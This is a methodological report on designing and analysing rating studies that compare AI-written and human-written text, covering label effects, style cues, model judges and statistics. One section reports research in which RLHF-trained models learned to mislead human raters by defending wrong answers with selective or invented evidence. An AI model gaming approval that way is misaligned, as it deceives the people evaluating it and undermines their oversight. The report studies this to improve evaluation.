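|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| AI label | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The smallest penalty for the AI label is 3.8 − 3.7 = 0.1, and the largest is 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5. If these hints affect ratings more than any clue readers would pick up by themselves, the penalty without demand effects lies between the two.

Every team should publish its recruitment advertisement and rater instructions word for word. Klein and colleagues reviewed the method sections of papers in two psychology journals and found very little about what might have shaped participants' or experimenters' expectations.

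### Telling readers the author or making them guess

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 readers with a background in computing or statistics judge summaries of machine-learning papers. Each summary came from the paper's authors, from a small language model given the full paper, or from the authors with edits by the model. The researchers told about half the readers which kind each summary was. The others guessed, and were right 35 times out of 98, close to the one in three expected by chance.

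| Mean trust, from −2 to 2 | Readers who guessed | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust, even in summaries written entirely by the model. For those summaries the rise was only 0.03, from 0.51 without disclosure to 0.54 with it. They count this as an increase because 0.54 was statistically distinguishable from zero and 0.51 was not, but comparing each figure with zero does not test whether the two differ from each other.

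The larger rises may have come from the order of the questions. Before they scored anything, the guessers answered four questions about whether a model had been involved and had to explain their reasoning. The readers who knew the author skipped these questions. Disclosure could therefore have raised trust in that group, or the questions could have lowered the guessers' trust by making them suspicious. A third group, told nothing about authorship and asked about it only after scoring, would separate the two effects. That group would also need a different welcome page, since this one described the study as being about summaries by humans and language models.

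Telling readers the true source shows how they respond to disclosure, but it doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the label. Asking them to guess the source shows whether they recognise it and which qualities they associate with it. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that guesses can't show whether readers' beliefs about the source shaped their scores or the other way round.

### Revealing the author and asking again

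Some researchers collect a score, reveal the author and then ask for the score again. This compares each reader with themselves, so differences between strict and generous readers cancel out. Nakano and colleagues did this with 261 Japanese participants, who read short texts and rated the writer's trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. They then read that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and rated the writer again. GPT-4o had written every text, apart from minor corrections. Ratings fell further as the stated share rose, and trust and likability fell most for personal writing such as a letter to a friend in hospital.

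Asking the same question twice suggests that the answer should change. Nakano and colleagues strengthened this suggestion by revealing the study's purpose before the second rating and asking participants to explain any changes. Everyone answered twice, so repetition alone can't explain why ratings fell more at 90% than at 10%. But a reader who sees "90%" may also infer that the researchers expect a bigger drop.

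Labeling a text "0% AI" amounts to labeling it human-written, and many readers who saw that label said they thought more of the writer, so the 0% group is not a neutral baseline. Each participant also rated four texts, apparently finishing both ratings of one before starting the next. If so, from the second text on, the "before" scores would come from people who knew a label was coming.

One extra group of raters could learn something irrelevant between its two ratings, such as the word count, to show how much scores change without the label. A second extra group could see the label from the start and rate only once. If the label effect is the same in that group, rating twice did not cause it.

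The problem may be small. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who largely dismissed the worry and recommended before-and-after designs whenever possible. The paper also points out that their advice is based on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

### One impression on every scale

Raters who like a text may raise every score they give it, including the one for accuracy. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers rated each summary on 18 statements. The statements closest to accuracy, about plausible information and freedom from factual bias, fell statistically into the same group as "is of high quality" and "is trustworthy". The more accurate summaries may also have been better in other ways, or readers may have formed one opinion and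 applied it to every statement. We can't tell which explanation is right from scores given by the same people.

A simple precaution is to have raters score accuracy first, on a separate page they can't return to, and then give their overall impression. The argument for this order is mostly common sense, and it has a drawback. Readers answered detailed questions about one version of a summary, then saw all three versions and chose a favourite. They picked the version they had examined only 22% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Close scrutiny seems to have made them like it less. Raters should therefore answer the same questions about every text before comparing them.

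It is safer to have different people rate accuracy and style. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.6 when the same people give both, but at 0.2 when different people do. Most of the correlation in the first case then comes from individual raters' overall impressions rather than from the texts. But using separate raters can't remove a bias that nearly all readers share, such as a tendency to trust fluent prose.

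### Who the raters are and what they earn

Raters close to the research team are likely to know what it hopes to find. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the three people who scored each task came from the team's own lab and knew the project's general aims, but they had little chance to favour a particular model or description because they did not know which was used for each piece of work. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, 16 of the 69 readers came from the authors' own institution, and half the readers knew who had written each text. Outside raters are preferable, but if a team must use colleagues, it is more important to hide the source of each text from them than the hypothesis.

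Payment can create expectations too. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, had 159 reviewers compare edited summaries of computer science papers with the originals on a 0–100 scale. Reviewers did not know whether the edited text was originally written by AI or a human. They earned an extra $8 if their score on a randomly chosen summary fell within 10 points of the median of three reviewers' scores.

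The bonus was meant to discourage careless answers, but it rewards agreement. Suppose a reviewer thinks a summary deserves 80 and expects the other two reviewers to give it about 50. If the others give 50 and 52, the median is 52, so the reviewer would miss the bonus by honestly scoring 80 but earn it by scoring 60. Reviewers who expect their colleagues to share a prejudice therefore have a reason to score in line with it, even if they don't hold it themselves.

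It is better to pay raters for correct verdicts on texts with planted errors. If a text contains 2 errors and 10 correct claims, a rater might earn 50 cents for each error caught and lose 20 cents for each false alarm. A rater who marked every claim as wrong would then earn $1 and lose $2. Payment rewards effort but can't replace knowledge, and Huang and colleagues' specialists missed planted errors even with part of their fee at stake. Perceived quality has no correct verdict to reward, so a flat fee is safer.

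## Style that raters mistake for accuracy

Raters who don't know who wrote a text and have no reason to please anyone can still misjudge its accuracy because of its style. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests model judges with pairs of answers that exploit this. One pair answers the question of what happens to a phone left plugged in after it reaches 100%. The correct answer says plainly that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong answer says that phones die and cites a 2021 paper. In another pair, the wrong answer calls it an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow after death.

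Raters rely on such cues because they can notice a reference in a second but need minutes to check it. The cues have some value because people who know a subject often do write at greater length, more confidently and with sources. But a language model can produce all of these whether or not it has the facts right. A cue distorts a comparison of AI and human texts whenever it is stronger in one group of texts than in the other.

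### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same. They showed 179 Americans answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Some participants saw the answer with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence of about nine words on how sure the model was. Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

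Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. In signal detection terms, this was a change in response bias. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The researchers measured it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. It was 0.57 without an explanation and 0.54 with a long one, a difference that could be due to chance.

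A long explanation also gives reasons, and readers are sensible to be more confident in an answer that comes with reasons. But these models explained their wrong answers as readily as their right ones, and most readers knew too little about the subjects to notice the errors.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length with a newer model, GPT-5. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 of its answers to reasoning questions, and seven of the answers had a planted error in the conclusion. The professionals caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers (95% interval 13% to 42%), 54% in medium ones (36% to 71%) and 31% in long ones (17% to 49%). The intervals overlap, and there were only two or three wrong answers at each length, which is too few to conclude that medium length is best. Each question also had an answer of only one length,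 so the medium group may have had easier questions. A better design would include a short, medium and long version of each answer.

Length can also lower a text's rating when a program does the checking. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers seemed more faithful to their source documents than wordy ones, but only because they had fewer claims for the model judge to reject.

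### Confident and fluent wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure each answer sounded. With all three models, readers were most confident in answers that said "I am sure", less confident in those that said "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that said "I am not sure". This is a reasonable way to interpret a careful speaker. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording therefore misleads readers when it is unrelated to that estimate.

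In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to write cautiously or assertively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers then said whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
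| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers rank as the most accurate by the crowd workers' marks but the least accurate by the researchers' marks. The experiment didn't hold accuracy fixed, because changing the tone also changed the content. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the rise in their column could be due to chance. But even if all three groups contained the same number of errors, the crowd workers still marked three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones.

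Hosking and colleagues also asked for answers in simple and in complex language. Crowd workers found errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, so complex language made little difference to how often they found errors.

Fluency is harder to vary on its own, because clumsy sentences are often unclear and readers can't judge a claim they can't follow. The evidence is therefore mostly correlational. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined which qualities predict people's choice between two long answers, using about 5,000 pairs, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Coherence and completeness were the best predictors, and fluency and factuality were both moderate predictors.

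The low weight for factuality may be partly due to measurement error, because VeriScore, which was used to measure it, wrongly rejects many true claims. Readers may care about facts somewhat more than the result suggests.

### Formatting

Bold type, headings and lists make a text look organised, and a reader may assume that the author's knowledge is organised too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. They estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its odds of winning, holding the other features and the model's identity constant.

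| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold type | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headings | +6.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (could be chance) |

These effects are modest. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means one wins 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. The estimate also depends on which other features the calculation includes. When it included only formatting features, bold type appeared to raise the odds by about 20%, because longer answers usually contain more bold type, so the estimate also picked up the effect of length.

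A model that highlights the right words may also write better answers, so these findings don't show that bold type itself wins votes. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment with fixed content could settle the matter. Such an experiment would be easy to run, because removing bold type doesn't change a text's claims. A team could show each text with bold type to half its readers and without it to the other half.

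### Citations

A citation suggests that a claim has support and that the reader could check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no links, one link or five links. They added the links after the chatbot had written its answer, so the links couldn't affect its accuracy. Some people saw relevant links, while others saw links from earlier participants' questions.

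Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for differences between participants, and random links by 0.13. There is only weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random links increase trust, because, given the spread of the scores, a gain of 0.13 would arise by chance more than one time in five. The effect of relevant links is much clearer. Readers hovered the mouse over a link for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, so most of that extra trust came from links they had not inspected.

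In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers by models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a program to check whether each cited page supported its claim. A one-unit increase in supporting citations, on the study's standardised scale, went with 33% higher odds of winning (coefficient 0.285), and the same increase in irrelevant citations went with 31% higher odds (0.273). Voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. But longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind, so length may account for part of both figures.

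Researchers who had the cited sources at hand chose differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length had no clear effect.

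These results conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues held the spread of sources constant, so a higher citation count in their analysis largely reflects repeated citations of the same sources. Miroyan and colleagues' overall figure for citations, which was also positive, was based on the number of sources. Some disagreement probably remains, because the researchers knew the subject and could open the papers, and either could make them less impressed by many references.

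Labels beside a text can also affect how much people trust it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated chatbot answers shown with different signs of reliability, such as a confidence level or a source. Ratings differed only slightly between signs. But before participants learned which answers were right, the type of sign influenced their trust about as much (partial eta squared 0.003) as the answer's correctness did (0.002), and the topic influenced it more than either (0.011). Once they knew, correctness had the largest influence and the effect of the signs mostly disappeared.

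### When models learn what raters like

AI text may be especially rich in these cues because developers train models on human approval. They collect people's judgements of sample answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. This process rewards confident mistakes if raters approve of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that are now long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training just described. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, without knowing whether the answer came from before or after the training. The researchers compared these judgments on questions that the model got wrong both times.

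| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences from a public website | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, although the model's accuracy barely improved. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The three-minute time limit probably made raters easier to mislead, since the passages ran to several thousand words, too long to read carefully in that time. Raters with an hour might have been misled less often.

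Training on approval tends to remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. In a study that compares AI and human texts, the errors may therefore differ in kind as well as in number, and raters could catch a smaller share of those in the AI texts, even under perfect blinding.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

When raters give an overall score, each decides how much accuracy matters. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group mark ten types of error in the same answers. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so a model that always answers and is often wrong could outscore one that declines when it lacks the answer.

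Asking about errors directly helps, but the wording of the task matters. These workers only said yes or no for the whole answer. To test them, the researchers included answers to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant. Although the instructions told them to judge facts separately from relevance, they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, which looks like the halo effect.

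Raters should mark the exact words that are wrong and say what is wrong with them. Researchers can then compare each mark with the reference standard to calculate a catch rate and a false alarm rate, which they can't do with a score of 3 out of 5. Marking errors and scoring overall quality can rank texts in opposite orders even when both methods work properly. Suppose leaflet A is warm and clear but has two wrong doses, and leaflet B is dull but has none. Readers may score A higher, while a pharmacist who marks errors will prefer B.

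Professional raters are the better choice for marking errors, provided they have sources and time. The researchers in Hou and colleagues' study had sources. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study could search the web, but they earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, so they had little reason to search for long. Ordinary readers are still the right raters for judging how a general audience will receive a text.

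### Model judges and their taste for model text

Model judges respond to style, as people do, but not always to the same style. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one model judge rate 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models, on 11 scales from 1 to 5. The stories were not labeled by source.

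| Mean score out of 5 | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model, human stories | Model, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The model judge scored the AI stories clearly higher on all 11 scales, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six scales, so its scores on those scales couldn't separate better AI stories from worse ones.

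Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the stories came from five different models, so a general preference for polished AI prose would explain the results equally well. The human stories were Reddit posts written to different prompts, which could explain some of the gap, though human readers saw little difference between the same stories. The study shows that hiding the source doesn't make a model judge neutral, but because fiction has no reference standard, it can't show how often such a judge gets facts wrong.

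Other preferences vary from model to model. Hou and colleagues gave their pairs to four open models. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, whereas Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, hardly did. But Skywork was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations. Adding an instruction meant to counter the preference for length left at least 97% of each model's decisions unchanged, so telling a judge to ignore a cue is a poor substitute for removing it.

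Giving the judge a way to check facts can work better. In Findeis and colleagues' test with planted errors, web search helped GPT-4o a great deal when its instructions were simple. With detailed instructions, which asked the judge to write its own answer first, search raised its agreement with the known answer only from 78% to 80%. The detailed instructions had already provided much of the benefit of search. Since they cost less, a team should try them before paying for a search on every claim.

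### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same length and format for all texts | Differences in those cues | Content that needed the extra room |
| Pairs of texts that differ in one fact | Nearly all differences in style | Any estimate of how often real texts are wrong |
| Statistical adjustment for style | The measured link between style and scores | Real quality that goes with the style |
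| Checking before scoring | Some of the reliance on cues | Time, and the reader's natural impression |

Pairs that differ in one fact, like the two answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, are best for testing whether raters notice errors. To also measure the effect of a cue such as a citation, researchers can write four versions of each text: correct and incorrect, each with and without the cue. Pairs in which only the wrong answer has a citation are not enough, because a rater who picks the wrong answer may have been swayed by the citation or may have believed the claim anyway. Researchers can tell which only if they also test the wrong answer without the citation.

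Statistical adjustment works on texts that nobody can rewrite, and public leaderboards use it for that reason. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model a strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. The adjusted version adds a term for each feature of style:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + length effect × (length of A − length of B) + the same for bold type, headings and so on

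The computer finds the strengths and effects that best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone. On Compar:IA's data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, and the terser GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting the ranking brought it closer to the models' abilities. They compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't use these votes, for 38 models that appear in both. The correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. The small drop for formatting could be chance, but there is no sign that adjustment helped. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

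Adjustment can do harm because a longer text may be better for good reasons. Suppose AI leaflets average 400 words and score 0.5 points higher than human ones, which average 300. Across all the leaflets, each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 more points, so the adjustment leaves the AI leaflets ahead by

0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

But longer leaflets also list more side effects and warnings, and readers may have valued those. The votes alone can't show whether they did, so the researchers add 100 words with no new information to some leaflets. If this padding raises scores by only 0.1, then length itself explains 0.1 of the lead, and the other 0.3 that the adjustment removed was credit for completeness. The fair lead is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If padding raises scores by the full 0.4, the adjustment was right.

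Asking both authors for 300 words from the start makes this adjustment unnecessary, but the study then measures who writes the better 300-word leaflet, which may not be the leaflet a hospital would print.

The most direct solution is to have raters check the facts before they score anything. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores followed specific errors more closely when they had looked for those errors. Giving raters more time without a procedure may not have the same effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time spent barely correlated with accuracy (0.10) among people who judged claims with various kinds of help, and those who had evidence or explanations to read were often confident when they were wrong. Raters need to see the reference standard and record a verdict for each claim.

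Raters who check claims are no longer typical readers, who rarely check anything. This is another reason to have different people rate accuracy and perceived quality.

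## Sample size, analysis and reporting

The number of texts in a rating study often matters more than the number of raters, but teams usually plan around how many raters they can afford. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) cites a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

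### Why texts are a sample too

A hospital that tests ten AI leaflets wants to know about the leaflets the model will write next, not just those ten. Some of the ten will be better than usual by luck. Suppose leaflets from the same source differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error, which measures how far a study's result typically lands from the true value by chance, is then at least

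√(0.5² ÷ 10 + 0.5² ÷ 10) = 0.22

for a source effect based on ten AI and ten human leaflets. Extra raters can't reduce this figure, because they only measure the same 20 leaflets more precisely. With fifty leaflets per source it falls to 0.10. If the true source effect is 0.3 points, a study with ten leaflets per source will detect it only about a quarter of the time, even with unlimited raters. Fifty per source raise that to about 85%.

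Ignoring variation between texts in the analysis is worse than having too few texts. Suppose AI and human leaflets are equally good on average, and 200 raters each score all 20 leaflets. The researchers calculate the gap between each rater's average scores for the two kinds, and these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error seems to be 0.5 ÷ √200 = 0.035, so any difference above 0.07 looks significant. But the chance selection of leaflets typically produces differences of about 0.22. About three in four such studies would therefore report a source effect that doesn't exist, when the intended rate is one in 20. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that in extreme cases false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended.

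Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticized psychologists who tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Likewise, if an analysis ignores differences between texts, its conclusions extend to other readers only when they read exactly the same texts.

A team can often use more texts without giving each rater more to read. If 60 raters have time for 20 leaflets each, the team can split them into five groups of 12 and give each group its own set of ten AI and ten human leaflets. The study then covers 100 leaflets instead of 20, with the same 1,200 ratings. Judd and colleagues show that spreading texts in this way increases a study's chance of detecting an effect whenever texts differ. The drawback is the extra work of writing and fact-checking more leaflets.

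### Why label effects need fewer texts

When every text appears under every label, an excellent leaflet raises the average under each label equally, so its quality cancels out when the labels are compared. The label's effect can still differ between texts. A label might lower the rating of a warm personal letter by 0.6 points and that of a list of side effects by only 0.2. If the label effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √20 = 0.04 with 20 texts, 0.1 with four and 0.2 with one.

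Wang and colleagues used only one news article, so their estimate of the label effect is sound for that article but gives little basis for saying how large the effect would be for another. Wells and Windschitl (1999) say researchers should use several examples of a category, which they call stimulus sampling, whenever the examples might differ.

### A model with raters and texts

Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), recommend a mixed model, which allows for differences between raters and between texts in one calculation. For a study that crosses source and label, it can look like this:

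score = m + aS + bL + cSL + (r + uS + vL) + (t + wL) + e

S is +½ for an AI-written text and −½ for a human-written text. L is +½ for an AI label and −½ for a human label. The values below come from the invented example at the start of this report, where the four means were 3.8, 3.4, 4.1 and 3.7.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Average of the four means | 3.75 |
| a | Source effect | +0.3 |
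| b | Label effect | −0.4 |
| c | How much the label effect on AI texts differs from that on human texts | 0 |
| r | How generous this rater is | Varies by rater |
| u, v | How this rater's response to the source and the label differs from the average | Varies by rater |
| t | How good this text is compared with others from the same source | Varies by text |
| w | How this text's label effect differs from the average | Varies by text |
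| e | Everything else, including a rater's taste for one particular text | Varies by score |

For an AI text with a human label, the first four terms give 3.75 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 4.1. If the rater usually scores 0.3 higher than others and the text is 0.5 worse than a typical AI text, the expected score is 3.9. If the rater gives it a 4, e is 0.1.

Statisticians call m, a, b and c fixed effects, because they are the same for everybody. The terms for raters and texts are random effects. The computer estimates how widely they vary, then uses that spread to work out how far a and b might change with new raters and new texts. In R, a free statistics program, the lme4 package fits the model with one line:

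`lmer(score ~ source * label + (source + label | rater) + (label | text))`

The model's terms have to match the design. If each rater sees only one label, the analysis cannot separate v from r, so v has to be dropped. Judd and colleagues also warn against software settings that treat texts as nested within raters, as if each rater had read a different set, when all raters read the same ones. That mistake amounts to ignoring the differences between texts.

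*Label Over Logic?*, the experiment on faulty arguments, used a mixed model that accounted for some participants being more generous and some comments being better than others. The model had no term like w, so it treated a label's effect as equal for every comment of the same kind. The researchers also considered only participants when calculating their sample size. The reported effect is so large that neither choice is likely to have created it, but a smaller effect might disappear in a fuller model. As a useful check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a model that needs only the order of the answers, because a mixed model of this kind treats the step from 1 to 2 on a scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. They reached the same conclusions.

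### A thousand claims are not a thousand observations

Fact-checks have a similar problem. Claims in one document share an author, a subject and often a source, so errors tend to cluster. Suppose 40 documents contain 25 claims each, 20% of all claims are false, and the correlation between claims in the same document is 0.1. Once a checker has found one false claim in a document, any other claim in it has a 28% chance of being false. The design effect measures how much information this clustering costs:

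design effect = 1 + (claims per document − 1) × correlation = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4

The 1,000 claims give only as much information as 1,000 ÷ 3.4 = 294 independent claims, so the margin of error for the share correct is 4.6 percentage points, not 2.5. Checking 100 claims in each of the 40 documents would take four times the work and raise the equivalent number of independent claims only to 367. Checking ten claims in each of 100 documents would raise it to 526 with the original amount of work.

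The formula also applies to guesses about the source. If three raters make 30 guesses each, and guesses by the same rater correlate at 0.1, the 90 guesses provide about as much information as 23 independent ones.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant result can mean that two sources are nearly equal or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

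To support a claim of equality, researchers first decide what difference would be too small to matter, for example 0.2 points in either direction. They then run two tests: whether the difference is reliably above −0.2, and whether it is reliably below +0.2. Both succeed if the 90% interval lies entirely within those bounds. (It is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

| Invented study | Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
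|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.38 | Not shown | Not shown |
| B | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Not shown | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

Studies A and B found the same difference, but only B supports a claim of equality. Study C found a real difference, but one too small to matter. With ten texts per source and the spread assumed above, the 90% interval for a source effect extends at least 0.37 points on either side of the estimate, so a study of this size cannot show equivalence within 0.2 points.

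Showing that two groups are equivalent takes large samples. Lakens calculates that each group needs 70 people for bounds of half a standard deviation, 191 for 0.3 and 429 for 0.2, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. When researchers have no theory or practical need to guide them, Lakens suggests setting the bounds at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That makes it too easy for researchers with small samples to conclude that the groups are equivalent. With 100 people per group, the bounds would be 0.41 standard deviations, which is larger than many published label effects. A hospital should instead decide what difference would change its choice of leaflet before seeing any scores.

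### Dropping people who missed the label

Researchers often remove participants who fail the manipulation check, which undoes the random assignment if the label influences who passes. Suppose the label has no effect on ratings. Half the readers are careful and rate a text 3.2, and the other half are hurried and rate it 4.0. Hurried readers tend to assume that a person wrote the text, so most of them pass the check if the label says a person wrote it.

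| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers who pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Hurried readers who pass | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Mean score, everyone | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Mean score, those who pass | 3.58 | 3.40 |

The exclusions created an AI penalty of 0.18 points, about as large as the one Wang and colleagues found for a real article. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, urge extreme caution about such exclusions. Screening people with an attention check before they see a label does less harm, because the label can't have influenced whether they pass.

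Some recent research on AI disclosure still excludes participants who fail a manipulation check. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a set of experiments on crowdfunding, confirmed that its groups were balanced and then excluded 52 people for this reason. *Label Over Logic?* takes a better approach, with a main analysis of all 505 participants and then a second analysis of the 415 who correctly identified their label. Most results held in the second analysis, but the evidence that participants viewed commenters labelled "human with AI assistance" more favourably than those labelled "AI with human assistance" weakened from p = 0.006 to p = 0.072. This could be due to the smaller sample or to the kind of people who remained.

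Checks also misclassify people. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) re-examined an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news. About 82% passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three, and some of the rest had presumably understood the tips. If so, dividing the average effect by 0.66 overestimates the effect on those who understood. Nakamura and Imai combine the three checks to estimate that effect, and their estimate falls between the average effect and the divided one. Their method requires at least three checks whose errors are unrelated, which few label studies have.

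Participants who quit can bias a comparison in the same way as participants whom researchers exclude. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 85% of participants finished in the two groups with strategy briefings, compared with 92% in the other three. Those who finished a strategy briefing may have been more patient. To test how much this could matter, the researchers took a comparison group in which ten more people had finished, removed its ten highest scorers and recalculated the effect, then repeated the calculation with the ten lowest scorers removed instead. The two results give the range of effects consistent with the unequal dropout, assuming that the briefing never made anyone more likely to finish. A label study can use the same method if more readers quit after seeing "written by AI".

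### One score, many scales and a single model

Averaging several scales can hide a low score on the one that matters most. Suppose professional raters score leaflets for accuracy, clarity, warmth, layout and length. The AI leaflets get 3.0 for accuracy and 4.5 on each of the other scales, an average of 4.2. The human leaflets get 4.6 for accuracy and 4.0 on each of the others, an average of 4.1. The AI leaflets score higher overall because accuracy counts for only a fifth of the average.

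Keeping the scales separate can tempt researchers to report only whichever one shows a difference. If a label has no effect, each scale still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With 18 unrelated scales, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Scales usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but it remains well above 5%. Researchers should publish a dated plan that names one main measure for each research question. If several measures matter equally, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of measures.

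A study that uses one version of one model has a sample of one model version, however many texts that version wrote. Suppose its texts score an average of 0.4 points higher than human ones, with a standard error of 0.05, but this difference varies between model versions with a standard deviation of 0.3. As an estimate for AI models in general, the 0.4-point difference then has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.3²) = 0.30 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.0.

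Incomplete reporting of model versions also limits reviews. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found a large advantage in empathy for AI replies, 1.02 standard deviations (0.44 to 1.60). Only one of the four had clearly tested a model based on GPT-4, and the reviewers could not formally compare models because the studies' records of exact versions were incomplete. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review, published in July 2026, provides little evidence about current systems. A report should give the exact model version, the dates of use, the full prompt and the settings.

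### Reporting accuracy and perceived quality together

Here is an invented results table for 50 human-written and 50 AI-written leaflets with 25 claims each. Fact-checkers who did not know the source judged the claims. Readers scored every leaflet under both a "human" and an "AI" label, and a separate group guessed the source of unlabelled leaflets.

| | Human-written | AI-written | AI minus human (95% interval) |
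|---|---|---|---|
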